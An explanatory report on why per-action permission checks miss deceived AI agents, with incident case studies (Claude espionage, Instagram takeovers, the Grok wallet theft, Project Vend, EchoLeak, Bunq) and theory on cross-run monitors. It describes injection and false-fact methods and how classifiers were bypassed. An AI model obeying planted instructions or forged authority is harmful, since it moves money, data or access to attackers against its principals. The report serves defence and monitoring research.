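# Detecting manipulated AI agents whose harmful actions are all individually authorized

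## What a deceived agent is and why permission checks pass it

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as mail, files, code or payments, on behalf of a person or organization, called its principal. A deceived agent does harm because someone misled it, not because it meant to. Companies usually restrict their agents with permissions, which are rules about which tools an agent may use and within what limits. A deceived agent can follow all of these rules and still send its principal's money to a thief. Banks have faced a similar problem for years, because the victims of many scams send the money themselves, from their own accounts.

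### How an agent acts and how a permission check decides

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes step by step the loop in which an agent works. The agent's software keeps a growing text called the context, which starts with the developer's standing instructions and a description of each tool, followed by the user's request. The software sends the whole context to the language model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request such as "pay this amount to this account". The software executes the call, adds the result to the context and sends the longer text back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. The ordered record of everything the agent read, decided and did in one run is called its trajectory.

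A monitor is any program or person that watches an agent and can raise an alarm or stop it. The most common kind is the action-level check, which runs between a tool call and its execution and tests whether that call, taken alone, falls within the agent's permissions. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) models this check as a yes-or-no function of the system's current state and the proposed action. The inputs don't include why the agent proposes the action or who gave it the idea. A run counts as authorized when every action in it gets a yes.

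Within that scope the check works very well. Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, replayed 4,371 attacks that people had written for a public contest, which offered prize money for talking a simulated bank's payment agent into sending money where it should not go. The attacks were run against fourteen models, with and without a check on the amount and the recipient. On the contest levels where the policy allowed some recipients and forbade others, the models alone sent money to a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 trials. With the check in place, this happened in 0 of 69,297 trials. The check never reads the conversation, so persuasion cannot affect it. Uchibeke also wrote the specification that the check implements, but the result is a count of executed transfers, which leaves little room for generous interpretation.

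One level of the same experiment also shows where the scope ends. The agent's instructions on that level told it to process transfers that had a valid audit code, an approved recipient and an amount under the limit. Of 1,293 attack prompts, 809 led all fourteen models to request a payment, and the money always went to the approved recipient. The policy permitted all of these payments, but Uchibeke declines to judge whether any of them served a legitimate task, because permission alone is no evidence of that.

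### A forged email from a supplier

Suppose a company gives an accounts agent permission to read the company's mail, edit supplier records, and pay invoices of up to £10,000 to suppliers on record. A criminal posing as a regular supplier emails the company a new account number, saying the supplier has changed banks. The agent updates the supplier's record, and when the supplier's next invoice falls due, it pays £8,400 into the criminal's account.

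| Step | What the action-level check compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the email | The mail tool with the list of allowed tools | Pass |
| The agent changes the supplier's account number | The edit with the agent's right to edit supplier records | Pass |
| The agent pays £8,400 | The amount with the £10,000 limit, and the account with the supplier's record | Pass |

The payment passes partly because the check compares the account number with the supplier's record, which the agent has just edited. If the company kept approved account numbers in a list that the agent could not edit, as in Uchibeke's tests, the payment would fail. Permissions can therefore provide a real defense, but this one mostly moves the problem to whoever updates the list when a supplier changes banks. That person will receive the same forged email.

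Tightening the spending limit would not help either, because the company does owe £8,400 and a limit restricts only the amount the agent may pay, not the account it pays. Agents themselves can misread what they have been authorized to do. *ScamWorld* (2026) is a test environment that exposes web-browsing agents to online fraud. Deceived agents that had voiced some concern most often cited the user's request as their reason for going ahead (317 of 354), and sometimes treated a spending limit as approval of unexpected fees or of payments to private individuals. By contrast, 1,230 of the 1,700 agents that detected the fraud stated that the user's request did not authorize the website's terms. Agents also seem particularly vulnerable when making payments. After raising a concern, they still proceeded in 328 of 1,433 payment episodes, compared with 3 of 360 episodes where the site requested credentials,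 card details or access to a wallet.

### Deception by instruction and deception by false fact

The forged email could mislead the agent in two different ways. In the first, deception by instruction, the agent abandons its principal's task to obey an order that someone planted in something it reads. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *A2AS* (2025) describes a case much like the supplier example, in which a legitimate-looking invoice contains a hidden instruction and the assistant processing it replaces the vendor's account number with the attacker's. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C attributes the weakness to how language models work. A model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, without separating instructions from data.

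In deception by false fact, the email says only that the supplier has moved to a new bank and gives the agent no instructions. The agent believes this and does harm while faithfully carrying out its principal's task of keeping supplier records current and paying what the company owes. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) includes a similar case, in which an agent has to check invoices for signs of fraud and a planted note attributes mismatched account numbers to a "bank migration". The user's task stays the same, but the agent clears invoices it should have flagged. The note combines a false fact with a rule for closing such findings, as many real attacks probably do. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a 2025 attack email, disguised as a follow-up to a staff meeting, that told the recipient's assistant to submit an employee's details to an outside address and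 falsely claimed that the assistant was fully authorized to do so. The attack worked half the time in testing.

Choi and colleagues give the distinction a compact form. Write $I$ for the agent's instructions, $D_T$ for data it can trust (such as the sender field that the mail system fills in), $D_U$ for data an outsider can write (such as the body of an email), and $D_A$ for the attacker's text, which always enters through $D_U$. The symbol $\|$ means that one text sits inside another. An instruction attack succeeds when

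$$LLM(I, (D_T, D_U \| D_A)) \approx LLM(I \| D_A, (D_T, D_U))$$

that is, when the model behaves as if the attacker's text had been part of its instructions. A data attack succeeds when

$$LLM(I, (D_T, D_U \| D_A)) \approx LLM(I, (D_T \| D_A, D_U))$$

so that the instructions stay intact and the model treats the attacker's text as trusted data. Against the best agent defenses that Choi and colleagues tested, instruction attacks succeeded at most 0.7% of the time and data attacks up to 50%. Their attacks forge things like the sender of a message, which takes some technical craft. The supplier fraud needs less than that. The agent may read every field of the email correctly and still believe a false sentence in the body.

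Filters that scan incoming text for attacks have little to detect in such a case. OpenAI compares the task to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. The terminology is also unsettled. Simon Willison (2026) amended his account of an attack on a coding agent after a reader pointed out that the model had never followed an instruction from the malicious website, so "prompt injection" was the wrong term.

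### When the user is the deceiver

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection as coming from a third party, neither the user nor the AI. But the agent's own user can deceive it too. In a company, the person typing requests is often not the principal. A clerk might falsely tell the accounts agent that the finance director has approved a supplier's new account. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) sorts attacks on agents into types, with one category for users who invoke false authorization, urgency, exceptions or operational pressure, and separate categories for planted instructions and for false information that ends up as a value in a tool call.

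The lie does not have to be about money. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies agents under false accusation. In one case, an operator insists that an agent quarantined harmless files by mistake and orders it to restore them immediately, although policy requires a confirmed verdict from the security vendor first. When pressed again, the agent reverses its decision and calls a helper to restore the files.

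A monitor that judges an agent against the user's request is unreliable when the user lies. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, a Microsoft paper (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026), therefore does not trust the user's request. It derives the agent's purpose from the organization's policies, the agent's role and the developer's configuration, in that order of priority, and judges the request against that purpose.

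### The confused deputy

The basic pattern is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, which translated users' code into a form the machine could run, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. The compiler would also write debugging output to any file a user named, and one user named the billing file. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because it had permission to write in that directory.

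Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from the company to write the statistics and authority from the user to write the debugging output, but no way to declare which one it was using. He proposed capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and carry the right to write to it. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user without one for the billing file could not use the compiler to damage it.

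The accounts agent is also a confused deputy. An outsider with no rights over the company's records gets them changed through an agent that has those rights. Hardy's remedy does not work well here, though. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and recommends limiting the damage rather than hoping for a cure. He passes on a rule of thumb that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the accounts agent could no longer edit supplier records after opening an outside email. That would stop the fraud, but also every genuine change of bank details that arrives by email. The company needs to learn new account numbers from its suppliers, whereas Tymshare's user had no legitimate reason to name the billing file.

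### Authorised push payment fraud

Bank fraud specialists make much the same distinction. *Authorised Payment Fraud* (Jones, Kraft and Subramaniam, 2026) defines unauthorized fraud as fraud in which criminals steal credentials or exploit compromised systems and start transactions without the target's knowledge. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, the criminal tricks the victim into sending the payment. Password and device checks establish whether the customer is making the payment, and in APP fraud the customer is making it.

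The UK definition covers two situations under *Specific Direction 18* (2023), an order from the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR). In the first, the payer means to pay someone else but is deceived into sending the money to the recipient. In the second, the payer means to pay the recipient but has a false belief about what the payment is for. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banking trade body, calls these malicious redirection and malicious payee, respectively.

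The forged supplier email is an example of malicious redirection, because the company means to pay its supplier but pays a criminal. UK Finance counts such cases as invoice and mandate scams, and 68% of the losses from these scams in 2025 fell on business accounts. The example would be a malicious payee case if a firm that never intended to deliver anything got the agent to enter it as a new supplier and billed the company £8,400. The money would then reach the firm the agent meant to pay, and comparing the name with the account would find nothing wrong, because only the purpose of the payment is false.

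The legal category is narrower than the everyday one because the UK's refund rules cover only "consumers". Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) notes that this means individuals, very small businesses and eligible charities. A larger company that lost £8,400 this way would not be covered.

### Owners and delegates

An agent spends its principal's money under authority the principal gave it, so the nearest human case is an employee who pays a forged invoice, rather than a scam victim who spends their own money. UK Finance records a version of this as CEO fraud, in which a criminal poses as the chief executive and emails someone in the finance team to ask for an urgent payment or a change of payment details. OpenAI similarly compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to mislead the worker, so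 its systems cap the refunds.

This difference both helps and hinders detection. When a criminal has deceived the owner, the bank can call to check, but the owner will often confirm the payment. A deceived agent usually has a principal whom nobody has misled, who can answer questions about the task and may have put it in writing. Banks rarely have this advantage, and it disappears if the principal has fallen for the same email and orders the change personally. However, the principal's consent is less specific. A scam victim agreed to this particular payment under a false belief, whereas the company agreed in advance to a class of payments below £10,000 and may not hear of this one until the real supplier asks where its money is.

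### Four kinds of monitor

Monitors differ in what they compare:

- An action-level check compares one tool call with the agent's permissions.
- A trajectory-level monitor judges the steps of a run together, so it can connect an incoming email, a changed account number and a payment to that account.
- An intent-level monitor compares what the agent does with what its principal wanted or deployed it for.
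- A cross-run monitor compares two or more runs with each other, which matters because, as Pandey and colleagues prove, some violations escape every single-run monitor that never raises a false alarm.

Copty and colleagues treat fidelity to purpose as a stricter test than permission, because an agent may be allowed to use a tool and still use it for something outside its job. An intent-level monitor could flag the accounts agent for obeying a hidden order, since nobody at the company asked for that action. The false fact is harder to detect because updating a supplier's details and paying an invoice that is due are the agent's job. A run with a forged email can match an honest run step for step. The two runs differ in who owns the new account, and that may not show in anything the agent read or did.

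## Reported incidents of agents deceived into permitted actions

Deceived agents did real harm in three cases from 2025 and 2026. Spies used Anthropic's programming agent to break into companies and government agencies, hijackers took over Instagram accounts through Meta's support assistant, and a thief took about $174,000 in cryptocurrency from a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. In three other cases, researchers or journalists set out to deceive an agent and published the results. The Grok case is the only one in which an agent paid a thief, so there is little evidence about payments.

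### Spies who posed as security testers

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group that it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state using the agent Claude Code for espionage. Claude is trained to refuse such work. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and convinced Claude that it was helping with defensive testing. Their software then split each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or trying a password, and gave these to separate copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate in isolation. Honest security testers do the same things with the network owner's consent, and Claude had no evidence of that consent beyond what the operators told it.

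The operators also supplied the tools, including ones for running commands on remote machines and controlling a browser. They therefore permitted every tool call, although the owners of the networks had permitted none. The operators were Claude's own principal, and they deceived it about the purpose of the work. An intent-level monitor that believed them would have found Claude on task. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work by itself. Human approval of the critical steps, such as moving from scanning to breaking in, did not help because the attackers were the ones giving it.

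The group targeted about 30 organizations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, some of which involved data theft. According to Anthropic, "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection", so the sign was in the sequence of actions, probably across many sessions, rather than in any single task. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them. It does not say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot tell how long the cover story worked. Nor does it say whether the volume of requests, their speed (several per second at the peak) or the choice of targets triggered detection. Anthropic's own one-sentence account of the detection is the best public evidence that monitoring sequences of actions can expose a deceived agent.

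### Instagram accounts handed to strangers

In March 2026, Meta announced an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram that could, among other things, help people who had trouble with their accounts. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, relays reporting by the news site 404 Media that attackers simply asked the assistant to change the email address on other people's accounts. According to Tech Times' *Meta AI Support Breach* (2026), Meta confirmed that attackers had obtained password reset links for accounts they did not own and may have compromised 20,225 of them. Stolen account names went on sale on dark web markets.

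The assistant acted as if the user owned the account, so the user deceived it about a matter of fact. The assistant's job was to help owners regain access to their accounts, so the request fit both its permissions and its purpose. But it is debatable how much deception the attack required. Tech Times reports that the support system skipped email verification for six weeks, and comparing the address in the request with the address on file would have exposed the attackers. An action-level check could have made that comparison. Because that check wasn't running, Meta's case is weaker evidence against action-level checks than the number of victims suggests.

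The first signs came from outside the conversations. Jane Wong, a former Meta researcher, posted that someone seemed to have changed her password and that she could not log in. She could not tell whether this was an attack or a glitch in Meta's account settings. Owners who weren't trying to log in would have had even less evidence of a problem.

Reports differ on how long the abuse lasted. Tech Times gives six weeks, but Tangermann cites Telegram messages, reviewed by 404 Media, which suggest that attackers had known of the method for several months. Whittaker (2026), who had seen Meta's breach-notification letter, also calls the abuse "months-long" in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*. He adds that it worked on accounts without two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. Even on the shorter estimate, thousands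 of conversations could each have passed individually before Meta stopped them.

### A payment from Grok's wallet

Bankr is a service that trades and transfers cryptocurrency on written commands. Its agent, Bankrbot, also took commands from posts on X. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. Grok's account had such a wallet, and in May 2026 an attacker obtained 3 billion DRB cryptocurrency tokens from it.

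BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker first sent the wallet a Bankr membership token, which unlocked the agent's full range of transfers. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the rest from posts on X, because someone had deleted the original message. The attacker posted a text in Morse code, and Grok decoded it in a public reply. The decoded text was an order for Bankrbot to send the tokens, and Bankrbot carried it out.

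This was deception by instruction, carried out by an outsider with no rights over the wallet. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, describes the transfer as unauthorized, which it was in the everyday sense. But Bankrbot had received the command from the account that controlled the wallet, and the wallet had the right to make the transfer, a right the attacker had arranged himself. The forged email in the supplier example similarly changed the record against which the payment was later checked.

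The transfer was visible to everyone as soon as it happened, because the blockchain is a public ledger and Bankrbot announced the payment in a post, but by then it was too late to stop. The attacker moved the tokens, then worth about $174,000, to a second wallet and sold them, and his X profile disappeared within minutes. Bankr's founder later said that 80% of the funds had been returned. A group representing DRB holders disputes that the attacker returned the money out of goodwill, and says he offered to do so only after they had identified him.

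Tighter permissions would probably have prevented the theft. An earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored all replies from Grok so that one language model could not pass an attacker's orders to another, but the developers left this block out when they rewrote the agent. CryptoSlate also points to spending limits, human confirmation and lists of approved recipients. Such lists worked in Uchibeke's tests. A six-figure payment to an address nobody had approved is suspicious on its own, so it could have been spotted without decoding the Morse code.

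### The shop that gave away its stock

For months, Anthropic's Project Vend let people try to deceive an agent, with little harm to anyone. Anthropic and the startup Andon Labs set up a small shop in Anthropic's office, where an agent named Claudius chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by chat. Its original instructions, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, gave it the task "to generate profits". In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* took over a version of the shop for its newsroom. There, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, Claudius started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase.

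Joanna Stern's account for the *Journal*, republished by To Vima, describes two successful deceptions. In the first, the paper's director of data journalism made up a company rule, told Claudius that it was breaking the rule, and demanded that it stop charging. Claudius cut all prices to zero. Around the same time, it approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, supposedly for marketing, and gave that away too. It ended up more than $1,000 in the red. The spending limit didn't apply to the giveaways, because setting prices, even at zero, was part of Claudius's job.

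For the second version, Anthropic added another agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to supervise Claudius. A reporter then gave Claudius forged board papers that described the business as a public-benefit corporation whose mission included "fun, joy and excitement" among the newspaper's staff, and recorded a vote to suspend Seymour's powers and all for-profit sales. Claudius told Seymour, who eventually accepted the news, and everything was free again.

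In both cases, users who were not the agent's principal deceived it, mainly with false facts. Giving away snacks plainly conflicts with an order to make a profit, so a monitor that checked actions against the original instructions could have caught either deception. The forged papers were more dangerous because they changed the purpose itself. A monitor that took the shop's purpose from its company documents might have relied on the forgery and approved the giveaway. The Microsoft method described earlier, which ranks an organization's policies above the user's request, depends on users being unable to write those policies.

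Seymour's record is also relevant to having one agent approve another's actions. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that in the shops at Anthropic's offices, Seymour refused more than a hundred requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently but granted about eight times as many. Anthropic attributes this partly to the two agents sharing an underlying model and its blind spots.

The incidents at Anthropic's offices are more useful than the newsroom case for understanding how people notice such deceptions, because the newsroom staff carried theirs out in an open chat. When Anthropic staff were choosing a name for the chief executive, one of them claimed without evidence that a whole part of the organization had voted for a colleague's suggestion. Claudius believed it and, after a further request, announced that this colleague, Mihir, was now the actual chief executive. The project's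 overseers had to take back control. Another time, both agents were about to agree to a contract fixing the price of onions for January when a staff member pointed out that a 1958 law bans such contracts. Nobody had lied to the agents about the onions, but in both cases the people who stepped in knew something about the world that the agents did not.

Current agents are probably harder to deceive with the same tricks than these results suggest. Anthropic had added no special defenses, the newsroom's model had fewer safeguards than the public version of Claude, and the models involved are more than a year old.

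### Two demonstrations by security researchers

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a worker's email and files. An outsider could send one email with planted instructions that deceived Copilot into leaking data it had access to, without the worker clicking on anything. Reddy and Gujral describe in *EchoLeak* how the attack got past several defenses in a row, including a classifier Microsoft had built to recognize such instructions.

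Permissions did not stop the attack because Copilot legitimately had the access it used. The outsider who sent the email had no right to the files, but Copilot did, much like the compiler in Hardy's story. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes the discoverers' view that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data.

Researchers at Aim Labs found the EchoLeak flaw and told Microsoft about it in January 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the patch was finished in May and the flaw was made public on June 11. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, meaning that it worked on a product in use. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, so EchoLeak counts as a demonstration. Microsoft's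 statement is hard for outsiders to check, because the attack needed no click that a victim could remember.

*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes the second demonstration, which tested the assistant in the app of Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. Vissers and Van hamme sent a customer account €0.02 with instructions in the payment's description. When the customer asked for an overview of recent transactions, the assistant read the description and could present a convincing phishing message as its own. The attack required only the assistant's permissions to read transactions and answer the customer. Their company sells protection for agents, which gives them a reason to publish such findings, though they name Bunq as the client.

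The Bunq attack would have turned a deceived assistant against its user, who might then have been tricked into making a payment. The attack would not have moved any money by itself, so the bank would have seen an ordinary authorized push payment (APP) fraud, in which the victim sends the money. The assistant's role would have been visible only in its trajectory, the record of its steps.

### How each case came to light

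| Case | Real harm or demonstration | Deception and deceiver | Who noticed, and by what sign | Where the sign lay | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage through Claude | Real harm | False fact, by the principal | Anthropic, by sustained activity | In the sequence | Start unknown; ten days to map |
| Instagram takeovers | Real harm | False fact, by users | Owners, by changed passwords | Outside the run | Six weeks to several months |
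| Grok's wallet | Real harm | Instruction, by an outsider | Anyone reading the public ledger or Bankrbot's post | In one action, after it was complete | Visible at once |
| Newsroom shop | Staged test with small losses | False fact, by users | Staff who were in on it | Mismatch with purpose | Known from the start |
| EchoLeak | Demonstration | Instruction, by an outsider | Aim Labs, by searching for flaws | Outside any real run | About four months from report to patch |
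| Bunq's assistant | Demonstration | Instruction, by an outsider | Security researchers, by testing | Outside any real run | Not applicable |

In the Instagram and Grok wallet incidents, which most visibly hurt people outside the company, the harm itself revealed the attack. Only Anthropic detected a campaign by monitoring an agent's actions. It could see the requests that the campaign's operators sent to Claude for all their targets, while each target could see only the traffic on its own network.

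### What case reports leave out

Demonstrations of these attacks are far easier to find than reports of real victims. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counts four teams that broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. In November, researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale got nine of ten leading models to lift spending caps that users had set, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026). These demonstrations show that an attack is possible, but the researchers choose the target and try until something works, so their success rates don't measure the risk to an ordinary user.

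Criminals have also tried to deceive agents, but it is less clear what they achieved. Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found live websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) attributes financial losses to these campaigns, but its summary is machine-written and gives no amount, so the losses can't be counted as proven thefts.

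In October 2026, attackers took $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. According to Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack*, they used an infected computer and an internal AI tool to gain control of two other engineers' machines, where they found credentials they needed for the theft. Binance has not explained how they used the tool, so the theft cannot be classified. They may have deceived an agent, or they may have operated an ordinary program from a computer they already controlled. The loss was more than 30,000 times the Grok loss, so any total of the harm done through deceived agents would depend almost entirely on whether it included this case.

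The known cases don't give a base rate, the share of all runs that are harmful, because the reports include neither the number of harmful runs nor the total number of runs. Even for the 20,225 Instagram accounts, the reports omit the number of genuine requests the assistant handled in the same weeks.

The reported cases were also unusually easy to notice. Grok's token transfers appeared on a public ledger, and Instagram account owners were locked out of their accounts. When a company's agent pays a forged invoice, there is no public record or lockout to reveal it, and the company may record an ordinary invoice scam without asking whether a clerk or an agent made the payment. If an agent leaks a file or approves a false record, the loss may go unnoticed.

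## What a monitor can and cannot decide in theory

A monitor can miss a deception because its designers left out something useful, which better engineering would fix, or because it never receives the information it would need. Computer scientists began to distinguish these cases long before language-model agents existed.

### What a monitor can enforce by watching one run

In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor knows the steps so far, but not the steps to come or what the program would have done in other circumstances. Schneider proved that it can enforce a policy only if the policy has three features:

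- Each run is acceptable or unacceptable by itself, whatever happens in other runs.
- Later steps cannot make up for a violation, because the program might stop before reaching them.
- Every violation shows within a finite number of steps.

Informally, a safety property is a policy that forbids some "bad thing" from ever happening during a run. One of Schneider's examples is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. To enforce it, the monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file yet.

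A company could similarly forbid its accounts agent from paying an account whose number the agent changed because of an outside email. A trajectory-level monitor could enforce this ban, but it would have to keep records from one run to the next, because the invoice may fall due weeks after the email. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety Does Not Compose* that the agent safeguards they know of reset their record of risk whenever a run ends.

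This rule would also stop payments after every honest change of bank details. Schneider allows a monitor to enforce a stricter policy than its owner wants, though it then stops some acceptable runs. In the extreme case, the stricter policy permits nothing.

Rules about leaking information lack the first of the three features. Suppose a program reads a secret and prints the number 7. Whether the output reveals anything about the secret depends on what the program would have printed for a different secret, and this run alone does not show that.

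### Policies about sets of runs

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) develops a theory of such policies. A trace property is a set of permitted runs, and a system satisfies it if all of the system's runs are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, each described by the complete set of its runs. For example, "the average response time within each run is at most one second" is a trace property. The same limit on the average over all runs is a hyperproperty, because a slow run may be acceptable if the other runs are fast enough.

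Some hyperproperties are almost as easy to check as safety properties. Any violation of a *k*-safety hyperproperty can be proved with at most *k* runs. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that stores a secret in *k* pieces and must never output all of them, even across different runs. They proved that checking a *k*-safety hyperproperty amounts to running *k* copies of the system side by side and checking an ordinary safety property of the combination. Proving a 2-safety violation takes only two runs, but someone has to obtain two that together show the violation.

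### Permitted runs that break a wider policy

Pandey and colleagues apply this theory to agents. They study what they call compositional authorization failures, in which every action passes its local check but the actions together violate a global policy, meaning what the user actually authorized for the whole episode. The evidence for such a failure can be one run or a pair of runs. Their global policy has five parts:

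- **Intent:** the agent's actions stay within the user's task.
- **Purpose:** what the agent discloses depends only on information that its purpose allows it to use.
- **Provenance:** the agent's outputs do not draw on untrusted or off-limits sources in forbidden ways.
- **Consent:** disclosures stay within what the person agreed to, both one by one and in total.
- **Delegation:** the agent uses borrowed authority only after confirming that it still holds.

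Pandey and colleagues divide violations of these five parts into eight classes and arrange monitors on a ladder by what they can observe. A monitor on the lowest rung treats the agent as a black box. Higher rungs add the user's intent, labels for the purpose and sensitivity of information, a record of where data came from, the consent given for each action, the state of any delegated authority, and running totals of what the agent has disclosed. Monitors on the second-highest rung also track transfers between domains, such as from a private calendar to a public message, but only those on the highest rung can compare runs.

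The lowest rung detects none of the eight classes, and each step up adds one. Pandey and colleagues confirmed this with an automated solver and an exhaustive search of small models. They acknowledge that the even progression partly reflects how they defined the classes and rungs. The result still shows that better instrumentation can detect many failures that an action-level check misses. In their experiment with a live agent, a monitor that kept a running total of disclosures stopped every failure involving cumulative disclosure. The class that only the last rung detects is a kind of purpose violation.

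### The purpose condition and a leaking calendar

In Pandey and colleagues' main example, a user asks a scheduling assistant to find a time for a team meeting. The assistant may reveal when the user is free or busy, but not why. Suppose the user has the same free and busy times in two runs. In the first, one busy block is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In the second, the same block is a confidential job interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Both slots are free, so either offer is fine by itself, but someone who knew the pattern could learn about the interview from the offer.

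The pattern might come from an instruction an attacker hid in a calendar entry, or from a harmless way of choosing between equally good slots. A check on individual actions cannot distinguish between these causes.

The purpose condition makes this precise. Let $S$ be the set of all runs the agent can produce, and let $t$ and $t'$ be any two of them. Write $low(t)$ for the task and other ordinary inputs of a run, $hi(t)$ for the sensitive context the agent may read, and $obs(t)$ for what it discloses. The function $D$ picks out the part of the context that the purpose lets the agent use, and $\alpha$ picks out the features of the disclosure that matter to the policy. The condition is

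$$\forall t,t' \in S:\; low(t)=low(t') \,\wedge\, D(hi(t))=D(hi(t')) \;\Rightarrow\; \alpha(obs(t))=\alpha(obs(t'))$$

The condition requires the agent to disclose the same thing in any two runs with the same ordinary inputs and permitted context. The two calendar runs have the same request and the same free and busy times, but the assistant offers slot 10 in one and slot 11 in the other. An agent that can produce both runs therefore violates the condition.

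Pandey and colleagues' third theorem states that a monitor of single runs that never raises a false alarm detects no violation of this condition. The proof takes five steps:

1. Pick any run $t$, and imagine an agent that can produce only this run.
2. To violate the condition, the agent would need two runs with the same inputs and different disclosures. The only pair available is $t$ and $t$ itself, whose disclosures are identical. The imagined agent therefore satisfies the condition.
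3. A monitor of single runs bases its verdict on $t$ alone. It must give the same verdict whether $t$ came from the imagined agent or from one that leaks.
4. If the monitor raised an alarm about $t$, that would be a false alarm in the case of the imagined agent. A monitor that never raises false alarms must therefore let $t$ pass.
5. Since $t$ could be any run, the monitor lets every run pass, including both runs of every violating pair.

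The proof is short because it follows almost directly from the definition: a single run cannot break a policy about differences between runs. In practice, it matters more which policies have this form. Pandey and colleagues show that the purpose condition can fail only when the agent still has some choice after the inputs and permitted context are fixed, as it does when several slots are free. If the company required the assistant always to offer the earliest free slot, a monitor could check each run separately, because slot 11 would be wrong whenever slot 10 was free.

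A company that wants to keep this freedom can detect a leak in three ways. It can accept false alarms, for instance by blocking every offer made after the assistant has read why a slot is busy. It can test the assistant offline with different calendars, or it can compare runs while the assistant is in use. It can also prevent the leak by giving the assistant only the free and busy times, but it then loses any good use the assistant might have made of the other calendar details.

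### Nine models as judges of the calendar runs

Pandey and colleagues had nine language models judge ten versions of the calendar example, three times each. The versions differed in the slots, the hidden reason and the wording of the task. Each judge first saw the actions one at a time and then, in a separate test, saw both runs together.

| What the judge saw | Result out of 30 trials |
|---|---|
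| The violating runs, one action at a time | Eight judges never blocked an action; Kimi-K2.6 did so in 3 trials |
| Harmless runs that offered the same slot, one action at a time | Seven judges never blocked an action; DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 2 trials and Kimi-K2.6 in 1 |
| An obvious violation, in which the agent forwards data to an outsider on a planted instruction | All nine judges blocked it every time |
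| Both violating runs together | Eight judges caught the violation every time; Llama-4-Maverick did so in 17 trials |

The obvious violation shows that the judges were willing to block an action. Kimi's three blocks probably reflect general caution, since it also blocked a harmless run. Llama's result shows that a judge with access to both runs can still miss the difference.

The tasks were synthetic, and the three repetitions mainly tested whether the judges were consistent, so the evidence amounts to ten scenarios. Pandey and colleagues do not report how often judges given both runs flagged a harmless pair. They also rated six guardrails from their published designs, without running the software, and found that none compares runs.

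The test covers single actions and pairs of runs, so it leaves open how well a judge would do with one complete run. Xu (2026) tested this on a related problem in *The Oversight Gap*. A customer asks an assistant for a detail from their own file, such as a delivery address, and the assistant may give them another customer's detail by mistake. Xu chose the values so that the correct and leaked answers were equally plausible.

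Language models that read one complete session had a balanced accuracy of 50.5%, no better than guessing. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of leaks caught and the share of harmless sessions passed.) Telling the models to imagine a second session in which the other customer's data was different did not help (50.4%). The value they imagined matched the real one only 1.2% of the time. When Xu ran the second session and gave the models both, they reached 65.8%, or 90.0% with an explicit rule for comparing the sessions.

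Comparison is also difficult because the monitor needs to know which differences matter. When told to compare only the requested detail, Xu's models caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the answer. When told to flag any difference, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of harmless sessions. Pandey and colleagues had a similar problem when they audited Claude Sonnet 4.6 for calendar leaks. Their first analysis found a statistically significant leak, but the slots offered were the same, and the result turned out to come from a program that counted how often a certain word appeared.

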